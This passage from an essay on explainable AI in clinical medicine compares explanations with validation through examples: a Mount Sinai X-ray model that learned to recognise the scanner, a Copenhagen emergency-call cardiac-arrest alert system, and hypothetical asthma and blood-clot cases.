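Amann and colleagues give the example of a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from X-rays. It performed very well there and much worse elsewhere. The hospital had used one particular X-ray machine for its high-risk patients in intensive care, and the model had learned to recognise the machine. Testing at other hospitals revealed that something was wrong, but Amann and colleagues argue that explanations could have revealed the cause earlier, before clinical testing.

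This is a good reason for developers and auditors to use explanations, but a weaker reason to show them to every doctor, because someone reading a single X-ray cannot easily tell that the model is responding to the X-ray machine. In the University of Michigan experiment, clinicians missed a model's bias even when heatmaps pointed to it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote finds models with built-in explanations more promising than either post hoc explanation or reliance on proven reliability. Rudin, who argues for learning rules directly, reaches a similar conclusion. The asthma case supports this view, since the problem was found in models that were readable without a separate explanation. But building the rule into the model did not make it less dangerous, and recognising the danger took doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma.

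### An alert during an emergency call

The dispute is easier to judge when a clinician and a model disagree. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a system in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of these arrests. Speed is essential because patients are unlikely to survive 15 minutes without chest compressions.

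On recorded calls, the system recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts rarely acted on them adequately, and did not recognise significantly more cases than dispatchers without alerts. Amann, Vetter and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may not have trusted the system, partly because it raised many false alarms and gave no reasons for its alerts.

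This result supports Babic and colleagues' demand for trials with real users, because accuracy on recordings had not led to better decisions. It also shows that proof of accuracy may not be enough to persuade people. Amann, Vetter and colleagues propose highlighting the words that led to an alert, so that a dispatcher could notice a phrase that had seemed unimportant earlier in the call. Their proposal is a scenario that the trial did not test.

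They also argue that without an explanation, dispatchers can only obey or ignore the system, so it doesn't really support their decisions. This is too strong, because a dispatcher could still use the system's track record. Suppose that in 10,000 calls, the system gives 215 alerts that the dispatcher disagrees with, and 15 of these are real cardiac arrests, or about 7%. If the benefit of acting on a true alert is 30 times the harm of acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an arrest is above 1/31, or about 3%, so the dispatcher should act.

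Validation needs to report separately how often the system is right when people disagree with it. Overall accuracy would be the wrong figure to use here because it includes the easy calls, where the dispatcher and the system agree.

An explanation could improve on the 7% if it differed between true and false alerts. The table shows one invented possibility.

| Highlighted words | True alerts | False alerts | Chance of cardiac arrest |
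|---|---|---|---|
| Medically relevant, such as "not breathing" | 12 | 50 | 19% |
| Not relevant | 3 | 150 | 2% |
| All disputed alerts | 15 | 200 | 7% |

With these figures, the dispatcher should act when the words are relevant and could reasonably ignore the alert when they are not. But if relevant words appeared in a quarter of both true and false alerts, the chance that an alert was true would be 7% whether or not its words were relevant. The explanation would then add no information, although it might still persuade people. Only a study of past alerts could show which situation is real, so the case for explanation also depends on validation.

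### An asthma patient and a possible blood clot

Suppose a model rates a pneumonia patient with asthma as low-risk and the doctor wants to admit them. Testing on old records would favour the model, because similar patients did survive. But seeing a rule that asthma lowers the risk would give the doctor a sound reason to reject the model's advice. This is the kind of systematic error that Amann and colleagues have in mind.

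Babic and colleagues could answer that they want clinical trials, not just tests on old records. A trial that let the model decide whom to send home could reveal the problem, but only after some patients had suffered. Reading the rule beforehand takes almost no effort. Explanations are therefore especially valuable before a trial, when researchers can still remove a dangerous pattern.

Neither approach settles every disagreement. Suppose the hypothetical network outputs "pneumonia" for a patient with an opacity, a fever and a normal marker, but the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The rule "opacity and fever" fits both conditions.

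A validated probability of 56% is enough to justify antibiotics, but it doesn't rule out a clot, which needs different treatment. The doctor's reason for ordering a scan of the blood vessels in the lungs would come from the patient's symptoms and history, such as a swollen leg or a recent operation, neither of which is among the network's three inputs.
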